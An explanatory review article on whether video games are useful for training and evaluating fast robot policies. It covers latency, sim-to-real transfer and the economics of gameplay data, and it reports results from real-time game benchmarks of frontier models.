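# Video games as a testing ground for fast, embodied AI: what carries over to robots and what does not

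## How game-playing programs and robots are controlled

Artificial intelligence researchers have long used video games as test problems. In a well-known 2015 paper in *Nature*, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) described a neural network that had learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The company still works with games, and two of its staff, Moufarek and Bolton (2026), write in *From Atari to EVE Online* that the tasks its agents face there "may one day transfer to solving problems in the real world". Robots are an obvious candidate for such a transfer because a robot, like a player, has to turn a changing picture into movement, often within a fraction of a second.

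### Observation, action and policy

In a game where a character runs along a track while obstacles roll towards it, the program playing the game, called the agent, receives the screen image many times a second. This image is its observation. Each time, the agent either presses a key or does nothing, and this response is its action. The policy is the program or network that turns what the agent observes into its next action.

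An observation is usually incomplete. One frame shows where an obstacle is but not how fast it is approaching, so a policy needs several recent frames or a running summary of the past. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of simulation in robot learning, formalizes this. The world has a state $s_t$, the sensors supply an observation $z_t$ that depends on the state, and the action $a_t$ moves the world to a new state $s_{t+1}$. Since the policy does not receive $s_t$, it works from a belief, a probability distribution over possible states that each new observation and action updates.

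In a robot version of this example, the runner is replaced by a robot arm and the obstacle by a mug sliding across a table, which the arm has to catch. The observation becomes a set of camera images plus the arm's joint angles, and the action becomes a movement of the arm or gripper. In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) set robot arms a very similar task, with simulated objects moving at up to one metre per second and cameras recording 25 frames per second. Their policy is a vision-language-action model. Such a model starts as a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, and is trained further to output robot movements.

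Playing a game and controlling a robot have the same form as problems, but they differ greatly in what happens after the policy chooses an action. A key press either registers or it doesn't, while a robot arm has mass, its motors respond late and sometimes deliver less force than commanded, and a mug it is holding can slip.

### The control loop and latency

A control loop is the repeated cycle of observing, choosing an action and carrying it out. Its rate, in hertz (Hz), is the number of cycles per second. A game engine runs on its own clock, and each step of that clock is called a tick. At 60 ticks per second, a tick lasts about 17 milliseconds (ms). For robots, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a policy running at 10–50 Hz, or one new action every 20–100 ms.

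Latency is a separate quantity: the time between an observation and the moment the action based on it takes effect. Its parts are

- sensing, the time a camera or other sensor needs to capture and deliver a reading;
- computing, which covers cleaning up the data, estimating the state of the scene and running the policy;
- actuating, the time the motors need to respond to the command.

Lee adds the time that messages take to travel between these components. The total can be large even before counting the time a neural network takes to choose an action. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari with a real joystick and a camera pointed at the screen. Without the network's time, its measured latency was about 165 ms, close to a typical human reaction time. Latency can also vary from one cycle to the next. This variation, called jitter, can make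 control erratic.

At half a metre per second and a latency of 200 ms, the sliding mug travels 10 centimetres, roughly its own width, between the picture and the robot's movement. Unless the policy has allowed for that motion, the gripper closes where the mug used to be.

A robot with a fast control loop can still react slowly, because many robot policies produce a batch of actions, or chunk, each time the network runs, and the arm then works through the chunk. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of how well robot policies cope with changes in hardware, a 20 Hz loop carries out one action every 50 ms. One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, runs only once every eight actions, so 400 ms pass, and the mug moves 20 centimetres, before a new camera image can affect what the arm does.

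Xie and colleagues solve part of this problem. Suppose the network starts computing at step $t$ and needs $m$ steps to finish. It returns actions for steps $t$ to $t+n$, but the first $m$ of them are already out of date. Their system discards those and starts with the action for step $t+m$. Each movement then happens at its planned time, but the plan is still based on an old image, so the remaining actions will be wrong if something has knocked the mug sideways since then.

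Games can hide a policy's latency by waiting for it to respond. Javed and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks for learning agents work this way, like turn-based games, and according to Lee, so do many robot simulators. Suppose the runner will reach an obstacle in half a second, but the policy takes two seconds to compute a response. The policy will fail every time in live evaluation, where the game keeps running while it computes, but may jump perfectly in paused evaluation, where the game freezes until it responds. A score from one kind of evaluation therefore can't substitute for a score from the other.

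### System one and system two

Dodging an obstacle takes speed, while working out which of three doors a key opens takes several steps of reasoning, and there is usually time for them. AI researchers describe this contrast with two terms borrowed from psychology, System 1 and System 2. In the book chapter reprinted in Scientific American's *Of 2 Minds*, Daniel Kahneman uses System 1 for quick, automatic mental activity and System 2 for mental activity that takes effort and attention, such as multiplying 17 by 24.

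In robotics, "system one" and "system two" have become names for pieces of software. The survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses "system two" for a larger, slower network that handles reasoning and planning, and "system one" for a smaller, faster network that generates the movements. For the arm at the table, system two would interpret the instruction "catch the blue mug" and pick out the right object, and system one would move the arm to catch it. The two networks can run at different rates. In *LeVERB* (2025), a controller for humanoid robots, the vision-language network runs at 10 Hz and the movement network at 50 Hz.

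This is an analogy, not a claim about brains. Kahneman calls the two systems "fictitious characters" and says that neither is located in any one part of the brain. Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of process at all. *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, a paper on the terminology, cites an imaging experiment in which intuitive and deliberate judgments of facial expressions activated shared brain networks.

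Roboticists' use of "System 1" and "System 2" has drifted from Kahneman's psychology. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's account of its humanoid robots' software, describes a System 1 that sets joint targets at 200 Hz and, beneath it, a "System 0" that handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. Kahneman's scheme has only Systems 1 and 2, and it sorts mental processes by effort, so a chess master's instant recognition of a strong move counts as System 1. Roboticists sort mostly by how often a network has to run. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025), another two-speed robot model, fixes the ratio between its two systems' rates partly because its robot could not run them on separate graphics processors.

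### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward, a number that says how well things are going, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much of it as possible. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The runner might earn a point for every obstacle it clears. The arm is harder to reward. If only a finished catch earns anything, early attempts earn nothing and there is nothing to learn from, so designers often add a smaller reward for getting closer. Lee warns that each such addition creates an incentive of its own, and a badly chosen one can produce high returns without any catches.

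Behaviour cloning needs no reward. People perform the task while a computer records what they observe and do, and the policy learns to copy their actions. In games the recordings consist of screen images and key presses, while for robots they usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine by remote control. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes behaviour cloning as the most widely used approach in robot learning. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, a software library for robot learning, report that one small network, ACT, can perform well after as few as 50 demonstrations. However, Xie and colleagues found teleoperation unreliable for fast-moving objects, such as the sliding mug, because human operators react too slowly, so they wrote a program to produce the demonstrations instead.

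ACT also needs new training whenever the conditions of the task change. Pretraining and fine-tuning are meant to reduce how much new training is needed. Pretraining means training a network first on broad data, such as images and text from the internet or recordings from many robots. Fine-tuning means training it further on a small amount of data from the target task. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, carry over from the first stage to the second. The two terms describe only the order of training, and either stage can use behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning.

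### Games, research games and matched simulators

People use "game" and "simulation" for three quite different kinds of environment, and they often repeat a claim about one as a claim about another.

Google DeepMind's agent SIMA plays commercial games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim* from the screen image, using keyboard and mouse controls, without access to the source code. These games are designed to entertain people, so their physics doesn't have to be realistic. A character may jump three times its own height, and a mug may pass through a table if this doesn't bother players.

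A research game is one that scientists have written or adapted for experiments. The Arcade Learning Environment, for example, adapts old Atari games by wrapping them in software that sends each frame and the score to a learning program and accepts one of eighteen actions in return. The software makes experiments repeatable and can pause the game, but the physics is still that of an Atari game.

Engineers build a matched simulator to reproduce one particular robot and its surroundings, so that a policy can be trained in simulation and then run on the real robot. This is called sim-to-real transfer. In the notation of Aljalbout and colleagues, the simulator's next state should depend on the current state and action as it does in reality, and its observations should resemble those of the real sensors. The match is never exact, because real robot parts bend under load, friction changes with speed,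 and a draining battery weakens the motors. This mismatch is called the reality gap.

Engineers have two main remedies for mismatches between the simulator and the real robot. System identification means taking measurements on the robot and tuning the simulator to fit them. Domain randomisation means training across many versions of the simulator, with different masses, frictions and delays, in the hope that reality falls within the range. Lee notes that a policy that has to work under widely different physics may become cautious and imprecise on the actual robot. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, which is the difference in how well one policy does in simulation and on the real robot. A robust policy can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is flawed.

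Many reports of skills moving "from games to robots" are about simulators built to match the robot. Figure, for example, trained its System 0 entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then ran it on real machines, with no game involved. Games and simulators are easy to confuse because they can share software. CARLA and AirSim, two simulators discussed by Aljalbout and colleagues, run on Unreal Engine, which many commercial games also use. But a simulator is useful to a robot because it resembles that robot, so success with one is weak evidence that training on a game such as *Valheim* would help a robot arm catch a mug.

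### Three senses of transfer

Even once the kind of environment is clear, the statement that games help robots can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

Transfer of methods means that a training technique from games also works on robots. The robot's network may be trained from scratch, so that only the technique comes from the game. For instance, Javed and colleagues trained their joystick robot with a stored buffer of past experience, a technique long used for Atari games played in software. Researchers can test whether a method transfers by applying it to a robot and seeing whether the robot learns.

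Transfer of weights means that a network trained on games itself helps control a robot. The network is pretrained on gameplay and then fine-tuned on robot data. Comparing it with the same network fine-tuned on the same robot data, but without the gameplay, shows whether the games helped. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the games, a larger network, or the images and text used in earlier training.

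Transfer of rankings means that the model that is better at games is also better on robots. It's a claim about measurement, and it could hold even if no technique or weight ever moved across. Roboticists already ask the same question of their simulators. One common measure is the correlation between policies' scores in simulation and in reality. Another, which *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adopts from earlier work, takes account of how much each mistake matters:

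$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j v_{ij}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of policies. If the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, $v_{ij}$ is the difference between their real success rates; otherwise it is zero. MMRV stands for mean maximum rank violation, and a score of zero means the simulator put no pair in the wrong order.

A simulation can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are inaccurate. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies on a real robot and in simulation, over nine combinations of scene and task. The policy that did better on the real robot also did better in simulation in eight of the nine, although the simulated success rates were off by about 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth, a task with a cup, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, and the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. The MMRV (mean maximum rank violation)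 for that task alone is only 0.05, because the policies' real success rates differed by only 5 percentage points.

All of these comparisons run the same policy in simulation and on the robot. This is rarely possible with a commercial game, because a policy that outputs key presses can't control a robot arm. To test whether model rankings in such games predict rankings on robots, researchers have to compare whole models, usually trained separately for the game and the robot, on tasks that share neither observations nor actions. Good agreement between a robot and a simulation of the same scene doesn't show whether game rankings carry over to robots.

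## The case for games as stand-ins for robots, and the objections

The case for using video games as stand-ins for robots comes from several groups with different aims, and each of them gives only part of it. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Players and robots do the same kind of thing: they see, act and face the consequences.
2. Games demand quick action from raw images, as many robot tasks do.
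3. Gameplay is abundant, varied, safe and cheap to record.
4. What a network or a researcher learns from games carries over to robots.

Games and robots share the same loop and the same need for speed, which makes some carry-over likely. The low cost of gameplay explains why people hope for carry-over but doesn't make it more likely, since cheap data can be useless. Methods, weights and rankings can each transfer without the others, so a reader might accept the case for one and reject it for the rest.

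### A shared loop

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) starts from embodiment, which it describes as changing an environment by acting on it and learning from the results. Language models mostly lack this, because they learn from text and images that already exist. The team cites Moravec's paradox, in which chess and legal summaries have proved easier for machines than clearing a dinner table. In a game, an agent's actions at least affect what it sees next, so if it walks into a wall, the wall fills its view.

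This description is too broad, because it also fits a chess program, which observes, acts and receives the results of its actions. By Moravec's paradox, mastering chess doesn't help a machine handle the things on a dinner table. Because games and robots share this loop, the same learning algorithms can run on both, which is a good reason to expect methods to transfer. But the shared loop gives little reason to expect that weights trained on *Valheim* would be useful to a robot arm.

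The SIMA Team can reply that its games are much closer to robotics than chess is. SIMA 2 gets only the screen image of a three-dimensional world, so it has to work out where it is and what it can reach. Open-world games such as *Minecraft* also resemble the physical world in having no clear score to follow.

That reply seems right about seeing and acting, but less so about consequences. The SIMA Team's tests start from saved game states, so researchers can reload the game if an agent falls off a cliff. Robot failures are slow to identify and costly to recover from, according to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026).

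### Quick action from raw images

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Some of SIMA Team's tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and experienced human players often ran out of time. A player hunting a deer in *Valheim* has to creep up from downwind, strike fast, and make split-second decisions in the chase if the deer bolts. SIMA Team reports that its agent still struggles with combat, which includes hunting.

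Many games are slow, though. To pretrain robot policies, *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) recorded people playing 31 games, including the farming game *Stardew Valley* and the factory-building game *Satisfactory*. Researchers can also remove the time pressure from a fast game by pausing it. *AI GameStore* (2026), a proposal for testing AI on rebuilt versions of popular games, lists the mismatch between real-time games and slow models among its reasons for not using the originals. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing fast games and running them without pauses.

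A harder limit is that games can't demand reactions much faster than human ones, because people have to be able to play them. No game made for people has a counterpart to the 1,000 Hz loop that handles balance and contact in Figure's humanoid robots. Slower robot control does overlap with play. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of recordings from robot arms, contains actions logged at 15 Hz, and a keyboard player can work at about that pace, at least in bursts.

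Game images also contain help that a robot's camera won't capture in a real kitchen, such as on-screen instructions. In *The Gunk*, SIMA 2 worked out how to use a suction tool partly from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen.

### What 2D and 3D games exercise, and what both leave out

Two-dimensional games mainly exercise timing and tracking. In *Brotato*, a top-down shooter, an enemy's position on the screen is also its position in the game world. The player has to track many moving objects, guess where they are going and act at the right moment. A robot arm with a camera fixed above the table has much the same problem when a mug slides past.

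In a three-dimensional game the picture also changes when the player moves or turns, so the player has to separate their own motion from everything else's. They have to judge distance, remember what is behind them and find their way to places they can't see. Walls and crates also hide things from view (occlusion). Robots face all of these problems. Each DROID arm, for example, has a camera on its wrist, so the whole image shifts whenever the arm moves. Only about 32 of the roughly 259 hours of play that Choi and colleagues used came from 2D games.

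Both kinds of game usually lack touch, force and continuous control of joints. Picking up a cup in a game typically takes one key press. To pick one up with a DROID arm, a person controls the hand's position and angle in six dimensions and how far the gripper opens, and software converts these commands into movements of seven joints. The cup slips if the grip is too weak and may break if it's too strong. A broken cup stays broken and a robot's joints wear out, whereas a game character's body doesn't wear out and a player who loses the character can start again.

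Defenders of games can defend their simplicity as an advantage. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) argues that games are a better first object of study than the full complexity of reality because their rules limit their scope. SIMA Team argues that purpose-built physics simulators are also limited, because they contain only the realism, objects and other agents that researchers manage to build in. Commercial games come with crowded worlds, though their physics is worse.

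However, it matters which parts of reality the designers simplified. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes a paper by Togelius and colleagues, who write that well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". Players already know that keys open doors and that fire burns, and designers rely on this knowledge. According to *AI GameStore*, the human origin of games is a strength. People invent and pass on games to prepare for the challenges of the world, it argues, so the space of all possible games is a concentrated library of the skills people need.

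This argument looks backwards for robots, though it has some appeal for testing general intelligence. Most adults can hold a cup so easily that few designers would build a game around it, so the game handles the grip and the player decides what to do with the cup. Moravec's paradox is that machines have the most trouble with these effortless skills. Games are therefore likely to teach the least about the skills robots most need help with. The best answer is probably to concede this and claim only that gameplay could teach tracking, timing and navigation, and that robot data could teach grip.

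### Abundant, varied and safe

Interest in gameplay comes largely from the success of training AI on text. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, attributes much of AI's recent progress to vast amounts of training data, and says the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, or short pieces of text. Nothing similar exists for robots, because people don't record their joint movements and post them online. But millions of people play video games, and many of them upload the video. Investors are interested too, and Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, covers a company that trains models on game data.

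Most of that video has no record of the keys the player pressed, which is needed to train a policy. Choi and colleagues estimated the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. The model cost about $800 in computing to train, and it produced inferred actions, called pseudo-labels, for 1,055 hours of YouTube footage. These labels contain errors, so an hour of this footage isn't equivalent to an hour with recorded key presses.

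There are also legal limits. *AI GameStore* lists copyright and the privacy of players' data as obstacles to using commercial games in a public benchmark. SIMA Team licensed its games from the studios, and Moufarek and Bolton say that this kind of research requires deep partnership with developers. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, count privacy as an advantage of gameplay, although they still had to check their recordings and remove sensitive material. It is unclear how much of the world's gameplay a laboratory can use.

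The variety in the games and in the robot data is hard to compare. Choi and colleagues use 31 games with different rules, from trucking to battle royale. DROID covers 564 scenes in 52 buildings, and its task instructions use 86 different verbs, but the model of robot arm is always the same. The games have a wider range of goals, while DROID has more of the variation a household robot would meet, such as real clutter and lighting.

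Safety is the least controversial part of the premise. In *A Call for Deeper Collaboration between Robotics and Game Development*, Leite, Ahlberg and colleagues point to situations that are dangerous or hard to stage in reality, such as traffic accidents, deep-sea work and experiments that would put people at risk. But safety also changes how people behave. Players of *Grand Theft Auto V*, which supplied almost 12 hours of the D2E recordings, don't drive as they would if they could wreck their own car or get hurt. A policy that copies them will drive the same way unless later training corrects it.

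### What an hour of play costs

Choi and colleagues conclude that collecting desktop data is substantially more cost-efficient than collecting robot data. For their dataset, 14 people recorded 335 hours of play in one month. For the DROID robot dataset, 50 collectors at 13 institutions spent 12 months gathering 350 hours.

They are very likely right about the direction of the difference, but the figures don't show its size because they cover only people and calendar months, not wages, equipment or hours worked. The totals work out to about 24 recorded hours per player and 7 per robot operator. Neither group can have been recording full time, so "one month" and "12 months" mostly reflect how the two projects were organised.

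Data collection for DROID was also deliberately slow. Khazatsky and colleagues wanted many different scenes, so a collector would typically gather about 20 minutes of data, then wheel the robot somewhere else and reposition and recalibrate the cameras. The project ran 18 copies of the same setup across three continents. A team could have recorded much faster by keeping one arm at one table, but the dataset would have been worse.

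The two totals also count different things. DROID's 350 hours include only successful attempts and leave out roughly 16,000 failures. The 335 hours of play include everything the group collected, though it used only 259 hours, from 20 games, to train and test its models. Both datasets contain idle time, but DROID has little. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a project on robot models, removed DROID's pauses and the episodes without usable instructions, and still kept 17.8 million frames, or about 329 hours at 15 frames per second.

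Robot data is also getting cheaper. *MolmoAct2* describes a two-armed recording setup built from off-the-shelf parts for under $6,000. That is still more than a gaming computer costs, and the operator has to be there in person, but groups much smaller than a consortium can afford it.

### What an hour of play is worth

None of this settles whether gameplay is a bargain, because an hour of play and an hour of robot data aren't the same product. Let $c_g$ be the cost of an hour of play and $c_r$ the cost of an hour of robot data. Let $w$ be the number of robot hours that one hour of play can replace without making the finished robot any worse. Then play is the better buy when

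$$c_g < w\,c_r.$$

If play costs a twentieth as much as robot data, an hour of it only has to replace three minutes of robot data to break even. That is a low bar, so the idea deserves a serious test even from people who think games are a poor substitute for robotics. But $w$, the hours of robot data that one hour of play replaces, could be zero, or negative if the network learns habits that later training has to undo. It will differ from task to task and will probably fall as the amount of play grows.

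An hour of DROID contains around 217 short successful episodes, each with three stereo camera views, the arm's commands and a written description of the task. Nearly all of it is relevant to an arm that has to pick up a mug. An hour of gameplay contains screen images, key presses and mouse movements, but no information about how far to bend an elbow, and some of the hour is spent on menus and maps.

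The comparison could come out differently for fast reactions. Xie and colleagues found that teleoperators are too slow for fast-moving objects, while people playing the shooter *Apex Legends* react to such objects all the time. An hour of that game may well contain more examples of quick, well-timed responses than an hour of DROID, though the responses come from a hand on a mouse rather than a gripper. So $w$ might be close to zero for gripping but fairly high for timing. The only way to measure it is to train robots with and without the game recordings.

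Commercial games also compete with other sources of robot data. Leite and colleagues suggest building games specifically to collect it. *From Gameplay to Policy* (Ma, 2026) does this with a virtual-reality kitchen in which players handle objects with their own movements. The method extracts where the player touches an object and what state the object should end up in, but discards the movements because a robot's hand differs from a person's. With only a handful of real demonstrations for each task, this raised success rates by 10.0 percentage points in simulation and 18.3 on real robots. The result is encouraging for games in general, but this game was designed around handling objects, unlike *Valheim*. World Labs instead turns a real robot's task into many simulated variations. Commercial games are worth using only if they beat these alternatives as well as the cost of operating an arm by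 hand.

### Whether it carries over

Choi and colleagues give three reasons why training on gameplay might help a robot. First, gameplay data pairs images with actions, whereas ordinary pretraining pairs images with text. Second, play consists of long sequences directed at a goal. Third, the variety of games should make a network less likely to learn tricks that work in only one game. These are good reasons to prefer gameplay to captioned photographs, but weaker reasons to prefer it to robot data, which already has the first two properties. Choi and colleagues did test their networks on robot tasks, and they report gains.

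The SIMA Team cautiously describes games as a "scalable and safe testbed" and its agent as a promising path to *eventually* transferring skills to robotics. Part of its evidence is that SIMA 2, which trained only in games and research environments, could navigate photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Realistic images remove one difference between games and reality, but the differences in body and physics remain. The team's example of a physical use is a robot that takes keyboard and mouse commands. Other software would handle the robot's balance and grip, while the game-trained network would decide where to go and what to do there. This is a much narrower and more believable claim than saying that games teach robots to move.

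Togelius is open-minded about SIMA 2's use for robotics, but notes that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". It is harder because it includes the things games lack. The ways it is easier get less attention. A robot arm has the same body and works under the same gravity every day, while each new game has its own controls and its own rules for jumping.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of the paper by Togelius and colleagues, makes the common inference that an AI which can't handle an unfamiliar game, a controlled and simplified environment, is unlikely to cope with the unpredictable real world. That would follow if games were simply an easier version of reality, but not if they are harder in some ways, at least for a robot with one job. Such a robot might catch mugs reliably even if its policy is very bad at learning new games.

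According to the same summary, agents trained on a single game by reinforcement learning can fail when the colours or positions on the screen change. A network that fails on a recoloured version of its own game seems far from ready to have its weights transferred to a robot. SIMA Team and Choi and colleagues respond by training on many games at once. That should help with changes in colour and layout, but it can't teach a network about realistic friction if none of the games simulate it.

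Leite and colleagues, who work at Electronic Arts' research group SEED and at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, want roboticists to use realistic games as "digital sandboxes" for training and testing perception and decision-making. They don't argue that a network trained on a shooter will run a robot. They acknowledge that game engines trade fidelity for speed, and that any collaboration will need tuning for each domain and joint design of hardware and software. They also say that game researchers care about superhuman play, engagement and believable characters, while most roboticists care about precision and reliability. For physical interaction with objects, they propose that game developers should learn from robotics.

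### What would support or refute the case

The test for weights, which compares a network with and without gameplay pretraining, would be more informative with a third network, pretrained on the same videos but with the key presses shuffled so they no longer match the images. If the shuffled version helps the robot just as much, the benefit came from seeing a lot of video, not from the loop of seeing and acting. The type of game should also matter. Pretraining on *Brotato* should help an arm catch a sliding mug but do little for a robot looking for the right corridor. If every game helps every task equally, the explanation based on timing and viewpoint is probably wrong.

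The same kind of experiment can measure how much an hour of play is worth in hours of robot data. Suppose a robot arm trained on 100 hours of robot data performs as well as one trained on 80 hours of robot data plus 400 hours of play. Then 400 hours of play replaced 20 hours of robot data, so $w$ is 0.05. The play was worth using if those 400 hours cost less than the 20 hours they replaced.

Comparing rankings requires testing a good number of models, each both on robots and in games that run without pausing. A strong correlation between the two sets of scores would support the case for games, provided that simpler tests don't predict success on robots equally well. If scores from paused games do, the games' speed adds nothing to the prediction. If scores from an ordinary test of image understanding do, there is little reason to use games.

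One clear success shows that a method can transfer from games to robots, but published successes don't show how often this happens, because researchers tend to publish the methods that worked. A fair count would start with techniques that outperform the alternatives in games and check how many also outperform those alternatives on robots.

The case for games could also be right only temporarily. Gameplay data might help a robot arm that has 50 demonstrations and make no difference to one that has 5,000. Games would then be a substitute for robot data that people can't yet afford, and they would lose their value as recording setups get cheaper.

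## Frontier models in games that do not pause

A model that loses a live game may be too slow, or it may not know how to play. Researchers can tell which by keeping the task the same and changing only how long the model has to respond. If the model wins when the game waits for it, it was too slow. In 2026 several groups ran this experiment on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These models can choose a sensible key to press from a screenshot without special training on the game, but they often take several seconds.

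### A hundred minigames with an adjustable clock

*GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested models on 100 small browser games. In Rotating On-Screen Keyboard, the player enters an eight-character code by clicking keys on a keyboard that turns in three dimensions and keeps changing direction. A slow player clicks where the key used to be, and a slow robot gripper misses a moving mug for the same reason.

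For each game, a coding agent called the "creator" wrote the program and a solver, which could read the game's internal state but had to win with ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. An "auditor" agent, which couldn't edit the program, then looked for bugs and for ways to avoid acting in real time, such as a brake that stops the moving parts or a repeating motion that the player can plan around in advance. The creator fixed the problems and a new auditor checked again, until the game passed. To qualify, a game had to make the player need a recent picture of the screen to choose the right action, and that action had to lose value during a delay. A countdown or a moving background wasn't enough. Many early versions failed this test, and for 64 of the 100 games the creator had to develop a new game from the same source idea.

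This procedure has two weaknesses. The solver proves that a solution exists, but not that a player who sees only the screen can find it in time. Also, every agent involved was a copy of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Aggarwal and Welleck then tested on the finished games, so the games may reflect that model's blind spots.

In the main test, the models received only screenshots, used only the mouse and keyboard, and played at the hardest of five levels. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra won 9% of the games in real time. It won 17%, 48% and 57% when the games were slowed by factors of 4, 16 and 64, and 75% when they paused while it thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 won 5% in real time.

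Aggarwal and Welleck describe response times of ten seconds as common. In a game slowed 64 times, only 0.16 seconds of play pass in that time, which is close to a human reaction time. One of the two authors also played 20 of the games live, seeing each for the first time, and won nine (45%). With roughly human reactions, Astra therefore did about as well as the human player, although with only 20 games that player's true win rate could be anywhere between a quarter and two thirds.

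The last increase, from 57% to 75%, is harder to interpret. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as the game moves at all. But the model also received more frames in paused play, with three to six in order per response, covering up to 0.8 seconds, compared with a single screenshot in live play. Some of the 18 points may therefore come from a better view of the motion. The slowed games are a cleaner test of speed, and slowing alone raised Astra from 9% to 57%.

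Astra also scored 66% in a separate test. The creator made a second version of each game that doesn't require quick action, and the models played these versions live, without pauses. In the keyboard game, for instance, the keys now stay put while the player decides. Most of the redesigned games still require the player to follow changes over time, which may be why Astra scored lower on them than on the paused originals. When redesigned games with this requirement were paused, the pass rate of GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, rose from 20.4% to 31.4%.

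### Models that write their own reflexes

Aggarwal and Welleck at first forbade the models to write programs. When they lifted the ban, Astra's live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that compared the screen with small pictures of the keys, found the right one and clicked it within 200 ms. On the redesigned games, writing code raised the pass rate only from 66% to 74%, so most of the benefit in live play probably came from speed.

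In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this approach on 120 browser games. They compared two harnesses, the software that controls what a model receives and how its answers become actions. The older harness, VISTA, carries out one action per model call. Their own harness, AutoPILOT, also lets the model send a list of actions or write a short program, called a controller, that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds until it returns control to the model. The model in the main test, GPT-6.1 Sol, took a median of 6.1 seconds per call, in which time the sliding mug would travel three metres.

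With VISTA, which takes one action per call, the success rate fell from 56.1% in paused games to 38.3% in live ones. With AutoPILOT, which uses controllers and lists of actions, it fell only from 73.1% to 68.6%. The difference was largest in the 40 games where a player who does nothing loses, with VISTA falling from 56.7% to 16.7% and AutoPILOT from 73.3% to 62.5%. Another 40 games were turn-based, so a running clock shouldn't hurt, and VISTA won 55.8% of these paused and 60.8% live. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on *GameWorld* (2026), an independent benchmark of 170 browser-game tasks, where VISTA fell from 84.1% to 42.9% and AutoPILOT from 82.9% to 80.0%.

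AutoPILOT also led by 17 points on the 120 games when they were paused, so speed explains only part of its advantage. Each attempt allowed 100 model calls, so a model that can send many moves per call gets much further.

For robotics, the results on restarts matter more. Zhao and colleagues let the games start again after a loss. In the games where doing nothing loses, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of the time without a restart, against 8.3% for VISTA. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT reached 54.2%, while VISTA levelled off at 15.8%. The model's first controller usually failed, but the model used the failures to write a better one. This is a reasonable way to learn a browser game, but it is less suitable for a robot arm, which could break something each time it fails.

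The controllers also relied on how simple the games look. In a spaceship shooter, one controller found its own ship by looking for blue pixels near the bottom of the screen and the enemy's bullets by looking for bright magenta. Colour is a less reliable way to find a real mug, which changes colour with the lighting and can be hidden behind other objects. Aggarwal and Welleck similarly say that such scripts are difficult to write when a program can't reliably extract the relevant information from the picture.

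### Charging for thought by the token

A model's delay in live play depends partly on how much it writes before acting and partly on the company's servers and the network. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tried to separate these causes. Their benchmark has 50 tasks, of which 20 are games such as Snake and 30 are web tasks such as winning a live auction without going over a price limit. They ran it with three clocks. Under the Wall Clock, the task continues for as long as the model actually takes. Under the Paused Clock, it stops while the model responds. Under the Token Clock, it advances by an amount that depends on how many tokens the model produces, including its hidden reasoning:

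$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $f$ is the number of pictures the model can receive per second of task time, and $B$ is the number of tokens that fit between two pictures. Tang and colleagues set $f$ to 1 and $B$ to 64, so every 64 tokens take one second of task time. If the model reasons for 640 tokens, its action takes effect ten seconds after the picture it was based on. People playing the same games acted every 0.87 seconds on average. In that time a model can produce 55 tokens, enough for the action and perhaps a sentence of reasoning.

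Models often write far more than this. In one game of Gomoku (five in a row) with ten seconds per move, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the deadline but kept rechecking the coordinates. It produced 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds and ran out of time on its first move. Under the Token Clock, the same output would have counted as more than 23 seconds.

Tang and colleagues ran six models with all three clocks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed at its low reasoning setting. The Wall Clock figures are averages of three runs.

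| Model | Wall Clock | Token Clock | Paused Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3 | 44 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3 | 54 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.3 | 24 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 34 | 42 |
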